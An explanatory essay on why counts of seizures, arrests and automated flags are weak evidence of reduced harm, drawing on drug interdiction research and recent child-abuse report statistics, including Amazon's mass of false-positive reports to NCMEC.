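# Effort measures and outcome measures in judging enforcement and safety programmes

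## What enforcement and safety programmes can measure

Enforcement and safety programmes try to reduce a harm by finding, stopping or punishing the conduct that causes it. Drug squads, customs services, workplace inspectorates and the teams at technology companies that ban abusive accounts all do this work, and most publish figures about it. An effort measure records what a programme spent or did, such as inspections, seizures, arrests or bans. An outcome measure records the condition the programme exists to change, such as deaths, injuries or financial losses. Effort can rise for years while the harm stays the same, and the harm can fall for reasons unrelated to the programme. Judging whether a programme works therefore requires both kinds of measure and some way of connecting them.

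### From resources to harm

The Productivity Institute's *Investigating Police Productivity* (2024) describes policing as a delivery chain, in which budgets and other inputs become activities and activities become outcomes for society. The chain is long for drug interdiction, the interception of illegal drugs on their way into a country. The inputs include money, officers, patrol boats and scanners, which are used to patrol at sea and search containers. Some of these activities lead immediately to a seizure or an arrest. The overdoses, illness and crime that go with drug use are much further along the chain, and any effect a seizure has on them passes through the drug market.

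*Federal Domestic Illegal Drug Enforcement Efforts* (Celinda Franco, 2010), a review for the US Congress, set out the reasoning that links enforcement to drug use. US policy assumes that people will use fewer drugs if fewer are available, and interdiction is meant to help by making drugs harder, riskier and more expensive to traffic, sell and use.

For a bigger drug enforcement budget to reduce the harm from drug use, it has to pay for more searches, the searches have to find drugs, and the seizures have to leave less for sale. Buyers then have to use less, rather than pay more or switch to another drug, and the drop in use has to come among people whom the drug was harming.

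Seizures are especially weak evidence that the supply of drugs has fallen. Nicholas Dorn, in *Performance Management, Indicators and Drug Enforcement*, quotes a 1999 finding by the House of Commons Committee of Public Accounts on British customs. The committee accepted that customs had stopped some organisations from importing drugs, but it could not tell whether total supply had fallen, because other organisations might have made up the shortfall. Dorn adds that traffickers sometimes let an agency take a shipment and treat the loss as a business expense, so the agency records a genuine seizure without disrupting their business.

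Enforcement can also affect buyers directly. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Measuring the effectiveness of drug law enforcement* describes how police, even where they cannot raise the price of a drug, can increase the time, trouble and risk of finding a seller, which encourages some buyers to leave the market, for example by entering treatment. Such a programme could reduce harm without changing the price. Evaluators therefore need to know which route the managers had in mind, because that determines where along the chain to look for evidence.

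### The basic terms

Seizures and arrests are effort measures, although official documents sometimes call them outcomes. Franco describes figures on arrests, convictions and seizures as data on the outcomes of enforcing drug laws, but concludes that they cannot show whether enforcement reduces drug use. According to the Australian Institute of Criminology, police find most drug offences by looking for them, because few people report a drug sale they took part in, whereas victims report burglaries. The number of drug offences police find therefore depends heavily on how hard they look.

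The seizure count can therefore be interpreted in almost any way. An agency that seizes nothing can claim, as the institute points out, that there is no drug problem to find, while its critics can answer that it has failed to tackle one. An agency that seizes a great deal can also claim success, on the conventional view that the purpose of drug enforcement is to seize drugs. Since an agency can claim success whether it seizes a lot or nothing, the claim needs other evidence to support it.

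A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for one that nobody can measure directly. Analysts can't measure the amount of cocaine on sale in a city, for example, so they look at its price and purity, and at hospital admissions. A proxy is useful only if it closely tracks the quantity it replaces. James Q. Wilson (1993), in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, observed that the proxies police departments adopt for public safety nearly always measure process: response times, arrest rates, and the share of cases cleared. An arrest rate used as a proxy for safety is therefore still an effort measure and, like the others, may have no relationship to the level of crime.

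A harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by the people, hours, journeys or uses exposed to them. Suppose a city of 2 million people records 500 overdose deaths in one year and 520 the next, while its population grows to 2.2 million. Deaths rise by 20, but the rate falls from 25 per 100,000 residents to about 23.6.

A baseline is the value against which someone compares a programme's result, often last year's figure. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the programme. People often treat the two as the same thing, though they answer different questions:

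- reported change = observed value − baseline
- effect of the programme = observed value − counterfactual value

A programme's effect on deaths is the difference between the number that occurred and the number that would have occurred without it, which has to be estimated because nobody can observe it. The imaginary city had 520 deaths against a baseline of 500. If a more potent drug arriving that year would have raised deaths to 580 without the programme, then the programme prevented 60 deaths. If deaths would have fallen to 480 anyway, the programme did nothing useful and may have done harm. Comparing deaths with the baseline measures the programme's effect correctly only if the baseline happens to equal the number of deaths that would have occurred without it.

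British customs once included an estimate of prevented trafficking in its headline figure. Dorn describes this measure, called "drugs prevented", as the amount seized in an operation plus the amount an officer thought the same organisation would have trafficked over the following year, all valued at retail prices. The aim was reasonable, since breaking up a smuggling group should count for more than seizing the cargo it was carrying that day. But the agency relied on its own officers' judgement for the estimate. The estimate also covered only one organisation at a time, so it left out the replacement suppliers that worried the Committee of Public Accounts.

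### Why agencies report what they did

Agencies already have data on their own actions. Franco notes that US agencies collect workload statistics for planning, allocating resources and preparing budgets, so publishing a table of arrests takes almost no extra work. These tables still have gaps. The Drug Enforcement Administration counts the suspects it arrests, while the Marshals Service counts suspects arrested by every federal agency, and the two series do not match.

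Outcome data are usually held by other organisations. The Australian Institute of Criminology tested a broader set of measures with the national customs service and three state police forces. All four already looked at outside information such as public health data, but only one had made it part of a formal performance process. Habit seems to have been part of the reason the others had not. When the institute's researchers asked health agencies in those places for records without names, all but one supplied them. The data could therefore be obtained, although a standing arrangement would be harder to negotiate than a single research request.

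Outcome data also take longer to collect than seizure figures. A customs service knows what it has seized the same day, but the Australian health data came quarterly or annually, and the institute found long lags between the reporting of an incident and its entry in the records. Surveys fill some gaps, but small samples make their trends unreliable, and individual indicators sometimes move in unexpected directions without explanation. Dorn suggests reporting over three, five or ten years, since a trend fitted to five years of data is more meaningful than the difference between two years. Such long reporting periods suit the evidence, but they are less useful to a minister who has to defend this year's budget.

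Outcomes are also harder to attribute than effort. A seizure can be credited to the officers who made it, but a fall in overdoses might be due to them, to a treatment clinic, to a poor harvest abroad or to nobody in particular. Wilson argued that the police are not necessarily to blame when murders rise, or responsible for the improvement when they fall.

The US Congress tried to overcome these incentives with the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, which aimed to shift federal agencies from accounting for their activities to accounting for their results. In *Department of Justice* (2001), Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) assessed the department's progress on outcomes including reduced availability or use of illegal drugs. GAO could not tell how much progress the department had made on drugs. Two of the five drug measures had no target for the year, and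 another, positive responses to inquiries at an intelligence centre, had no clear connection with drug availability or use.

The department replied that it could not always separate its own effect from that of outside factors, and GAO agreed that measurement was difficult. The department also feared that numerical targets for some measures, such as its number of cases on Native American lands, would make law enforcement look like "bounty hunting". Both points are fair, but the department also denied that reducing the availability or use of drugs was part of its mission. GAO answered that dismantling trafficking organisations bears directly on drug availability, and its argument was the stronger one. Difficulty in attributing an outcome is a good reason to be cautious about cause, but if the department takes no responsibility for the outcome, its drug enforcement can be judged only by its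 activity.

### Wilson's four kinds of agency

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), James Q. Wilson sorted agencies into four types by whether managers can observe their staff's daily work, which he called outputs, and whether they can observe how the world changes as a result, which he called outcomes.

| | Results observable | Results hard to observe |
|---|---|---|
| **Work observable** | Production agency: tax collection, postal delivery | Procedural agency: workplace safety inspection, an army in peacetime |
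| **Work hard to observe** | Craft agency: an army at war | Coping agency: police patrol, diplomacy |

A tax office can count the returns its clerks process and the money that comes in. A general cannot watch every platoon but can see which side holds the town after the battle. Managers of a workplace inspectorate know how many sites their inspectors visited, but find it much harder to learn whether the visits made workers healthier. A police chief cannot follow each officer on patrol or say with confidence what the patrols achieved.

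Interdiction falls into two of these categories. Searching containers at a port is procedural work, because supervisors can log every search but not its effect on drug use. Running informants inside a smuggling group is closer to coping work, because supervisors can't see much of it. Neither has an observable result in Wilson's sense. On this account, an agency that publishes only its actions may be reporting all that its managers can see, rather than hiding anything.

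An agency's category can change, because better measurement can make a result observable. Wilson thought city-wide statistics hopeless for judging the police and proposed measuring their results on a small scale. He wanted departments to pick a neighbourhood, identify a particular problem (a bar with frequent brawls, a building that drug dealers use) and check conditions before and after they acted. They could track calls for help from the address, telephone a random sample of residents, or pay a resident to count the suspected dealers on the street at set hours. He acknowledged that some offenders would move elsewhere, which criminologists call displacement, but he read the evidence on burglary, robbery and drug dealing as showing that usually much less than all of the crime moves.

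Measuring effects in individual neighbourhoods works well for enforcement on a street corner but poorly for interdiction. A shipment stopped at a port might have gone to a dozen cities, so no single neighbourhood would show its absence. Evaluators of programmes that act on a whole market therefore have to look for effects across that market.

### What effort measures are good for

Effort measures are still useful. A legislature that funds patrols is entitled to know whether they took place, and a manager deciding where to post inspectors needs to know how many searches each port carries out. In a procedural agency, the record of work is also the main tool of supervision because it shows which offices have stopped inspecting or skipped required steps.

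Effort figures also help in interpreting outcomes. If overdoses fell in a year when the patrol boats never left harbour, the patrols cannot have been the reason. The Australian Institute of Criminology uses two imaginary drug markets to show how effort and outcome measures can be read together. In one, seizures and arrests hold steady while purity, availability, deaths and hospital stays all rise, which might suggest that enforcement is doing badly. In the other, seizures and arrests rise while the harms fall, which might suggest that enforcement is doing well, or that it has capacity to spare for more urgent problems. The institute trusts a pattern shared by most indicators more than any single indicator. This is sound, but agreement among indicators is much stronger evidence that the market changed than that the police changed it, since a glut or a shortage abroad could move all the indicators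 together.

The strongest reason to keep counting arrests, searches and seizures is that they are uses of coercive power against particular people, and the public has an interest in their number whether or not they reduce harm. Franco reports that federal prisons held almost 100,000 drug offenders in September 2008, more than 52% of all federal prisoners, and that holding drug offenders cost over $2.9 billion that fiscal year. Those numbers are weak evidence about drug use, but they are an essential record of how much money the government spends on the policy and how many people it imprisons. A count of banned accounts has a similar use on a smaller scale, because some of the people banned will have done nothing wrong.

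In a related argument about democracy, Dorn held that both citizens and officers need performance figures for drug enforcement, although some of his colleagues thought such figures impossible or a sham. He argued that even figures showing poor results would give managers something to act on. He borrows a distinction from the political scientist Neil Carter, who says that a few indicators work like dials, which give a reading against an agreed standard, but most work like tin-openers, which prompt questions. Effort measures are most useful as tin-openers, because a sudden doubling of arrests proves very little but gives an auditor good reason to ask what happened.

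### The questions to ask

A person judging a programme can take the questions in this order:

1. What do the programme's own counts show, and what else could have moved them?
2. Is there a sign of change in the market or activity that the programme acts on? For drugs, that means price and purity.
3. Did the harm fall, relative to the number of people or uses exposed to it, and how much of the fall is due to the programme?
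4. How many violations went undetected?
5. What is the right baseline?
6. If the harm is severe but so rare that a quiet year proves little, what other evidence is there?
7. How far do the same methods carry over to AI, where companies ban accounts and test safeguards, and governments try to stop the smuggling of chips?
8. Who chose the measures, and when? Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for moving it, makes this worth asking even of an honest agency.

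## What a count of seizures, arrests or flags can show

A count of detected violations is the product of two numbers, and the agency that publishes the count usually knows neither of them:

detections = p × N

The number of violations a programme catches depends on how many people attempt and on the detection probability, the chance that the programme catches a given violation. A customs service that finds 80 smuggled containers may have caught one in ten of 800 or four in ten of 200. In the first case 720 containers got through, and in the second 120 did.

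A rise in the count can mean better detection, more smuggling or both. Detection and smuggling also affect each other, because smugglers respond to the risk of capture, and how they respond determines whether the count rises or falls.

### Deterrence and replacement

Suppose that enforcement deters people, and that the number who attempt the violation is N = 1,000(1 − 2p), where p is the probability of detection. With no checks, 1,000 people would attempt it, and each extra percentage point of detection probability deters 20 of them. Real deterrence is unlikely to follow a straight line, but this invented formula keeps the arithmetic easy.

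| Detection probability | Attempts | Detections | Undetected violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 800 | 80 | 720 |
| 0.25 | 500 | 125 | 375 |
| 0.40 | 200 | 80 | 120 |

An agency that raised its detection probability from 0.10 to 0.40 would cut undetected violations by five-sixths, but its count of detections would rise from 80 to 125 and then fall back to 80. Anyone who compared the middle of that period with the end would see detections drop by 36% and might well conclude that the agency had reduced its effort.

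Suppose instead that traffickers replace whatever they lose. Buyers want 100 units of a drug, and traffickers ship enough to deliver all 100 after seizures. Since N(1 − p) = 100, detections are 100p/(1 − p). At a detection probability of 0.1, traffickers send 111 units and lose 11. At 0.3, they send 143 and lose 43. Seizures almost quadruple, but consumption stays at 100 units. Dividing seizures by total shipments does not solve the problem, because that share still triples.

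Most real markets probably fall somewhere between these cases, with traffickers replacing part of what they lose and some of them giving up.

### Cocaine seizures in the 1980s

US agencies seized 1.7 metric tons of cocaine in 1981 and 25.0 tons in 1985, nearly fifteen times as much. *Quantity Illusions and Paradoxes of Drug Interdiction* (Reuter, 1988) compares those figures with estimates of imports, which rose from between 38 and 68 tons to between 111 and 153 tons. If the import estimates represent cocaine that got through, their midpoints imply that the share seized rose from about 3% to about 16%, while the amount reaching the country grew to about two and a half times its 1981 level.

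Even the higher detection probability may not have been entirely due to the agencies. Smugglers have less reason to spend money protecting cocaine that is cheap to replace. The wholesale price in Colombia fell from $9,200 a kilogram in 1983 to $7,500 in 1986, and Reuter suggests that smugglers may have switched to cheaper methods that were easier to detect. If so, seizures rose partly because each lost shipment cost smugglers less.

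As the Coast Guard stepped up its patrols against marijuana, smugglers also divided the drug into smaller loads, so the average seizure fell from ten tons in fiscal year 1978 to five tons in 1986. The patrols then had to find more boats to seize the same tonnage, and stopping a boat carrying six tons costs as much as stopping one carrying eleven.

Reuter simulated how this kind of adaptation affects seizures and consumption. In the simulation, smugglers can choose among five sea routes, five air routes and one land route, on which couriers carry cocaine across the Mexican border. At first a shipment has a 20% chance of seizure by sea or air and a 10% chance by land, but the land route costs more in wages. The smugglers divide their shipments among the routes to minimise their total expected cost. Reuter then raised the chance of seizure to 50% on an increasing number of routes.

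| Routes with a 50% chance of seizure | Cocaine seized (tons) | Cocaine consumed (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 127.5 |
| Five | 58.3 | about 108 |
| Ten | 78.2 | 97.5 |

When only a few routes became riskier, smugglers moved to the others and consumption barely changed. With five riskier routes, seizures rose 86% and consumption fell 15%. With ten, seizures rose to about two and a half times their original level and consumption fell by slightly less than a quarter. Reuter thought it very doubtful that agencies could achieve a 50% seizure rate on every air and sea route at once.

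The exact tonnages deserve some caution because Reuter's figures are inconsistent. He gives the starting level of seizures as 31.4 tons in one place and 32.5 in another, and he says that smugglers lost 23% of shipments in the five-route run, where the tonnages imply about 35%. These discrepancies don't change the direction of the result. Enforcement reduced consumption in the simulation, but by far less than the growth in seizures would suggest.

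### Valuing a seizure by what it costs to replace

Reuter used the term "quantity illusion" for the belief that the weight of drugs seized is a useful measure of enforcement. He proposed valuing a seizure at its replacement cost, meaning what traffickers would have to spend to get the same amount of the drug to the point where they lost it. In the mid-1980s, that was about $5,000 for a kilogram of cocaine in Bolivia and almost $45,000 in Chicago. A raid that took 1,000 kilograms in Bolivia would have cost traffickers about $5 million, while one that took 200 kilograms in Chicago would have cost them about $9 million.

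The difference is so large because cocaine is cheap to make and risky to distribute. Reuter estimated that production accounted for about 1% of the retail price. Counting by weight therefore favours agencies that work near the source, where loads are large, over local police who seize small amounts that are expensive to replace.

He applied the same reasoning to arrests. One dealer buys ten kilograms a month at $30,000 each and sells them in two five-kilogram lots at $32,000 a kilogram, which adds $20,000 to the value of the drug. Another buys a single kilogram for $40,000 and sells it by the ounce, adding $30,000. Enforcement agencies scored the first dealer as the bigger target because he handled more cocaine, but the second did more of the work that traffickers would have to pay someone else to do after an arrest.

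Valuing seizures at retail prices, as British customs did in its "drugs prevented" figure, exaggerates what traffickers lose. By Reuter's figures for 1987, a pure kilogram of cocaine was worth about $30,000 on arrival in the United States and about $250,000 at retail, so using the retail price for a seizure at the border would overstate the loss more than eightfold.

Replacement cost is a clear improvement on weight, but it measures only the burden a seizure puts on traffickers. The effect on drug use depends on how much that burden raises the price buyers pay.

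### Arrests without a list of targets

Arrest totals count minor and major offenders alike. GAO's *DEA's Mobile Enforcement Teams* (2001) examined a programme that sent small teams of federal agents to help local police deal with violent drug gangs. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) reported that the teams had made 11,283 arrests and seized about 6,000 pounds of drugs between fiscal years 1995 and 2000. The teams averaged about 39 arrests per deployment, but the DEA did not compare the people and gangs each team targeted with those it caught. The total therefore does not show how many of those arrested were the violent offenders who had justified sending the teams.

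The agency also counted gangs it had "disrupted" or "dismantled", but had no written criteria for deciding when a gang qualified. GAO estimated that, of the deployment files that gave a reason for ending the operation, 96% cited the arrest of targeted individuals, 40% the disruption of a gang and 21% the dismantling of one. Arrests were thus much more common than the result the programme was meant to achieve.

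The Justice Department objected that a comparison with the original list of targets is misleading because targets often change during an investigation. GAO agreed that they change but wanted the comparison to account for this, which seems reasonable. It also asked for violent crime figures for the places where the teams had worked and, where practical, for neighbouring areas. Without figures for the neighbouring areas, the agency could mistake violence moving elsewhere for a reduction.

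### From seizures to "lives saved"

On 30 April 2025 the US attorney general, Pam Bondi, said that seizures of fentanyl, a very potent synthetic opioid, had saved 258 million lives in President Trump's first 100 days. That is about three-quarters of the US population. FactCheck.org asked the Justice Department for its method and published the answer in *Bondi Far Overstates the Impact of Fentanyl Seizures on American Lives*:

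3,400 kg × 0.1518 × 1,000 ÷ 0.002 = 258,060,000

The first number is the weight of fentanyl seized, the second is its average purity, and the third converts kilograms to grams. The last is two milligrams, the amount the department treated as a deadly dose. The arithmetic correctly gives the number of two-milligram portions of pure fentanyl in the seized drugs, but the department skipped the several further steps needed to turn portions into lives saved.

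The chance that a dose of fentanyl kills depends partly on the user's tolerance, which varies widely. Two milligrams can kill an adult, but regular users may take far more. Ramirez Uribe (2025), in *Trump-era fentanyl seizures have not saved up to 258 million lives*, quotes the drug policy researcher Jonathan Caulkins, who points out that usually nobody dies when someone takes a fentanyl pill. Some people take several a day for years.

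The department also ignored how many people take the drug. In a 2023 national survey, about 0.2% of respondents reported using illegally made fentanyl, equivalent to roughly 700,000 Americans. Even if the survey missed most users, the number of lives at risk depends on how many people are exposed to the drug, however many doses agents seize.

Caulkins notes that suppliers replace some of the drugs that are seized, so seizing 22 million pills does not cut the number taken by 22 million. In the worked example where traffickers replace everything, seizures would prevent no deaths.

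Finally, the claim uses a baseline of zero seizures. The DEA seized 24% more pills than in the same months of 2024, so it had seized about 18 million in those months under the previous administration. At most, the new administration could take credit for the effect of the increase.

The result is unrealistic when compared with actual deaths. About 55,000 Americans died from synthetic opioids in fiscal year 2024. Ramirez Uribe also quotes the health policy researcher Alene Kennedy-Hendricks, who knew of no way to estimate overdose deaths averted from seizures.

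Some of the criticism was weaker. Pompilio (2025), in *Pam Bondi Thinks Trump Saved Your Life*, objected that purity had ranged from 0.1% to 75.6% in earlier DEA samples, but an average weighted by quantity is enough to estimate the total amount of pure fentanyl. She also argued that, by the same logic, seizures under President Biden had saved 14 billion lives, but that figure treats the 64,000 pounds seized as pure fentanyl. The department's formula adjusts for purity and would give about 2.2 billion, still more than six times the population of the United States.

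Recent trends don't support the claim either. Border seizures of fentanyl fell from 27,000 pounds in fiscal year 2023 to less than 22,000 in 2024, and deaths also fell over much of that period. If each seized dose saved a life, we would expect deaths to rise as seizures fell. Seizures may still have prevented some deaths, since a shrinking supply could explain both declines.

### When most of the flags are wrong

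A count of automated flags may also include entirely innocent items, which is rarely a problem with customs seizures of drugs.

Suppose an AI company scans 10 million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its software flags 80% of the harmful conversations and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Because almost 10 million conversations are harmless, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about 10,000 false flags, compared with 800 correct ones.

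| | Correct flags | False flags | Total flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 800 | 9,999 | 10,799 | 7.4% |
| False-positive rate doubles | 800 | 19,998 | 20,798 | 3.8% |
| Harmful conversations double | 1,600 | 9,998 | 11,598 | 13.8% |

Doubling the false-positive rate raises the number of flags by 93% with no change in harm, while doubling the number of harmful conversations raises it by 7%. When harmful conversations are this rare, the number of flags depends mainly on how the company has set its software.

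A company may reasonably choose a sensitive setting and accept this many false flags if missing a harmful conversation is much worse than having someone read a harmless one. Reviewers can then discard the false flags and confirm the 800 correct ones. Those confirmed cases are comparable to seizures, with a detection probability of 0.8, and they exclude the 200 harmful conversations that the software missed.

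### A million reports from one company

This problem affected a real count in 2025. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the US clearing house to which technology companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives the number of reports connected with generative AI as 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Anyone who took these reports as a measure of harm would have concluded that harm rose 22-fold in one year.

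About 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon AI Services. Before training its AI models on data from the public web, Amazon had been scanning the data for matches with known abuse images. *Amazon Found High Volume Of Child Sex Abuse Material*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by NDTV Profit, includes Amazon's statement that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months and described a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Amazon had submitted 380,000 of those reports. The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, traced the widespread misreading of the figures to a single checkbox on the reporting form, labelled "Generative AI". Companies ticked it for images made with AI, for prompts asking for such images and, in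 Amazon's case, for possible matches in training data. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, the newspaper soon issued a correction saying that the figure included attempts to create abuse images with AI, but the correction did not mention training data.

Most of Amazon's reports did not involve abuse material of any kind. In a letter to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) said human reviewers had confirmed 4,376 of its 1,098,047 flags. The other 99.60% were false positives, and the company retracted them. According to Amazon's transparency report for 2025, the company had scanned billions of items. Even if the total was only two billion, the software wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,800 harmless items. A scanner can therefore classify almost every item correctly even when nearly all of its flags are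 false positives.

Amazon had deliberately chosen an over-inclusive threshold, which was sensible for cleaning training data because discarding a harmless picture does almost no harm. Sending every flag to NCMEC without human review was much harder to justify. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, law enforcement could not act on any of the 1.1 million reports because they contained no information about a location or a suspect.

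The number of reports still increases when Amazon's are removed. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the remainder, which includes more than 145,000 reports of people using AI tools to alter abuse files and more than 30,000 of people trying to create abuse material from an uploaded image and a prompt. Another 133,000 had too little information to show how AI was used. The categories add up to about 330,000 reports, roughly five times the total for 2024. Before NCMEC published this breakdown, Pfefferkorn concluded that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material. That conclusion now looks too strong, though some of the growth may have come from companies searching harder.

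Companies using the same reporting system also failed to label most of the AI-generated material they reported. NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos in reports from 2023 to 2025, but the companies had labelled only about 11,000 of these.

The 2026 count will be just as hard to compare with those of earlier years. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* says that Amazon now has people check the matches it finds in public web data before reporting them. If AI-related reports fall by a million, this change will probably account for most of the fall.

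### When a count is informative

A count of confirmed violations gives a minimum for the true number. Amazon's reviewers established that the web data contained at least 4,376 items of known abuse material, and the scanner may have missed others.

A count can also show a trend if the detection probability has stayed roughly the same. For example, if detections triple and the detection probability can't have risen by more than 20%, attempted violations have risen to at least two and a half times their earlier number. To argue this, an analyst needs to know that the staff, tools and reporting rules have not changed much, and that offenders have not found new ways to avoid detection.

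A new reporting rule can raise a count even if the underlying problem hasn't grown. Online platforms sent NCMEC 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, after a 2024 law made reporting compulsory. NCMEC attributes the rise to the law and regards the new figure as a more realistic picture of a problem that already existed. Changes in what counts as one report can also distort a trend. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*, the messaging company Discord is combining reports into 12-hour batches to reduce duplicates. This should lower its total even if abuse on the platform stays the same.

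A count is even more useful when we know what share of cases was checked. If customs officers open a random 5% of containers and find contraband in 40 of them, about 800 containers in total probably hold contraband, provided the officers rarely miss it. Random selection also stops smugglers from avoiding inspection by changing their route or paperwork. The 40 finds would be much harder to interpret if the officers had chosen containers that looked suspicious.

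Where coverage is unknown, analysts need an estimate of N that doesn't depend on the detections themselves, such as the import estimates Reuter used. Dividing detections by N gives the detection probability, and any uncertainty in N carries over to the result. Cocaine seizures in 1985 equalled 16% to 23% of imports, depending on which import estimate was right. If analysts instead assume that customs catches 10% of all cocaine and multiply seizures by ten, their estimate of smuggling will double whenever seizures double, even if the only change is that customs has become better at finding cocaine.

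## Drug prices and purity as evidence of reduced supply

Drug prices are evidence about supply that does not depend on how much an agency seized. If enforcement makes a drug more costly to bring to market, sellers should charge more for what gets through. The American drug policy researchers Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman developed this idea into a theory of enforcement in *Risks and Prices* (1986).

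According to the theory, most of what dealers earn is compensation for the risks of prison, losing cash or goods, and violence from other dealers. When these risks grow, some dealers leave the trade unless their income grows too, so prices rise and people buy less. Suppose a wholesaler sells 20 kilograms of cocaine a year and would want $500,000 to serve a prison term. If a new police squad raises his yearly chance of serving that term by one percentage point, he needs another $5,000 a year to stay in business, or $250 a kilogram.

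In Reuter's account, interdiction works in the same way. Smugglers have to ship more for each kilogram that arrives, replace boats, hire lawyers and, above all, pay crews more to risk arrest. He doubted that seizures could physically limit imports, because Americans consumed no more than about a third of the cocaine that producers could sell. He also doubted that seizures made supply erratic enough to put users off, since dealers held stocks and could usually buy from someone else. He therefore treated price as capturing nearly all of interdiction's effect on drug use. But he admitted that this was partly an assertion, and that he had seen no study showing that tougher enforcement reduced supply in an illegal market.

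### Adjusting for purity

A dealer can make a drug more expensive without asking for more money, by diluting it. Analysts therefore use the purity-adjusted price, which is the price divided by the share of the product that is the active drug. In 1987 a gram of cocaine cost about $75 on the street and was about 30% pure:

$75 ÷ 0.30 = $250 per pure gram

If purity falls from 30% to 20% while a gram still costs $75, the price of a pure gram rises from $250 to $375, making cocaine 50% more expensive. If the price of a gram instead rises to $90 and purity rises to 40%, a pure gram costs $225, so cocaine has become cheaper despite the higher asking price.

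The price per kilogram also rises as dealers split drugs into smaller lots. Reuter's figures for the third quarter of 1986 show a median of $27,000 a kilogram in sales of 10 to 100 kilograms and $34,500 in sales of one to ten. The DEA counted a 100-kilogram deal the same as a one-kilogram deal when it averaged prices. If the large deal cost $27,000 a kilogram and the small one $37,000, the DEA's method would give an average of $32,000, although the average kilogram sold for about $27,100. The DEA's average could therefore rise simply because agents had recorded more small deals.

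### From the border to the street

A price rise at the border reduces drug use only if it reaches the people who buy the drug. In 1987, a pure kilogram sold for $30,000 on arrival and $250,000 at retail, so a 10% rise at the border would have been $3,000. How much the retail price would then rise depends on how the dealers in between set their prices.

If the dealers pass on only the extra $3,000, the retail price rises by 1.2%. Reuter expected slightly more, because dealers also have to finance more expensive stock and protect it from thieves. He and Kleiman had calculated that, with financing alone, each extra dollar at the border could add at most $1.50 to the retail price. Allowing for theft too, he put the total retail increase at less than $6,000, or about 2%. If each dealer instead adds a fixed percentage to what he paid, the retail price rises by the full 10%, or $25,000.

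Reuter preferred the 2% figure because a dealer who used a fixed percentage markup would lose customers to rivals who charged only for their actual costs and risks. But the recent data fitted the 10% figure better. Retail prices had been falling almost in proportion to import prices, which he called an "uncomfortable truth". Because his argument was theoretical and data from the cocaine market itself went against it, the 2% figure is less secure than it may look. However, retail prices could also have fallen this way because more people became willing to sell cocaine in American cities, which would have shrunk dealers' margins whatever happened at the border.

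The two assumptions lead to very different estimates of what interdiction can achieve. Reuter supposed, generously, that a 1% rise in the retail price would cut consumption by 3%. A 10% rise in the border price would then reduce consumption by 6% if retail prices rose 2%, and by 30% if they rose 10%.

### Weaker supply or stronger demand

A higher price does not necessarily mean less of the drug is reaching the market, since prices also rise when more people want it. An analyst needs evidence of how much people are consuming to tell the two causes apart.

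| What changed | Purity-adjusted price | Pure quantity consumed |
|---|---|---|
| Supply shrank | Rises | Falls |
| Demand grew | Rises | Rises |
| Supply grew | Falls | Rises |
| Demand shrank | Falls | Falls |

Falling purity is a useful sign of scarcity because dealers who cannot get enough of a drug may dilute what they have. But they may also dilute it when demand exceeds a steady supply, so falling purity narrows the possible explanations but does not prove that supply has fallen. Deaths, urine tests and surveys give a rough idea of how much of the drug people are using.

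The table also implies that police can lower the price by driving buyers out of the market, because demand shrinks. A falling price therefore counts against a programme meant to restrict supply, but it may be compatible with success for one meant to discourage buyers.

### Studies of enforcement and price

Several researchers have tested whether tougher enforcement raises prices. John DiNardo (1993) found that changes in the weight of cocaine seized did not explain a significant part of the changes in its price. Weight is a poor measure of the burden on traffickers, though. Yuan and Caulkins (1998) tried four measures of enforcement in *The effect of variation in high-level domestic drug enforcement*. They used DEA records of seizures and undercover purchases from 1977 onwards to track the price of cocaine in one-gram and 80-gram deals and of heroin in six-gram deals. They tested whether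 enforcement in past months helped predict the current price, a relationship called Granger causality.

Yuan and Caulkins found that the number of seizures helped to predict prices, but they found no evidence that more enforcement led to higher prices. Later researchers cite the paper as finding that prices fell as seizures rose. Seizures may not have caused the fall, because a glut would both give police more drugs to find and push prices down, and the method cannot rule out such a common cause. The method also examines changes in enforcement, so it cannot measure how much the existing level of enforcement keeps prices up. Illegality probably makes cocaine much more expensive, since the drug is so cheap to produce, even if another hundred arrests would add almost nothing to the price.

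Kuziemko and Levitt (2004) did find an effect, estimating that the growth in imprisonment for drug offences had raised cocaine prices by 5% to 15%. That is a small increase for such a large and costly expansion of prison.

Dan Werb and colleagues (2013) compared government data on seizures, prices and purity over long periods in the United States, Europe and Australia. American prices for heroin, cocaine and cannabis, adjusted for inflation and purity, fell by 80% or more between 1990 and 2007, while seizures of these drugs generally increased. These trends can't establish how far prices would have fallen with less enforcement, but seizure totals would have badly misled anyone who used them to track supply.

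Harold Pollack and Reuter reviewed this literature in 2014 and found little evidence that raising the risk of arrest, imprisonment or seizure increased prices even at the market level that enforcement targeted, let alone on the street. They also warned that the studies were few and had serious problems with their data and methods.

Another review, *Retail price as an outcome measure* (2009), found only partial support for the predicted link and gave possible reasons. Traffickers may adapt quickly, or a market may grow so fast that the same number of police pose less risk to each seller. Price data may also be too sparse, since a quarterly series can miss a shortage of a few weeks.

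### US strikes on suspected drug boats

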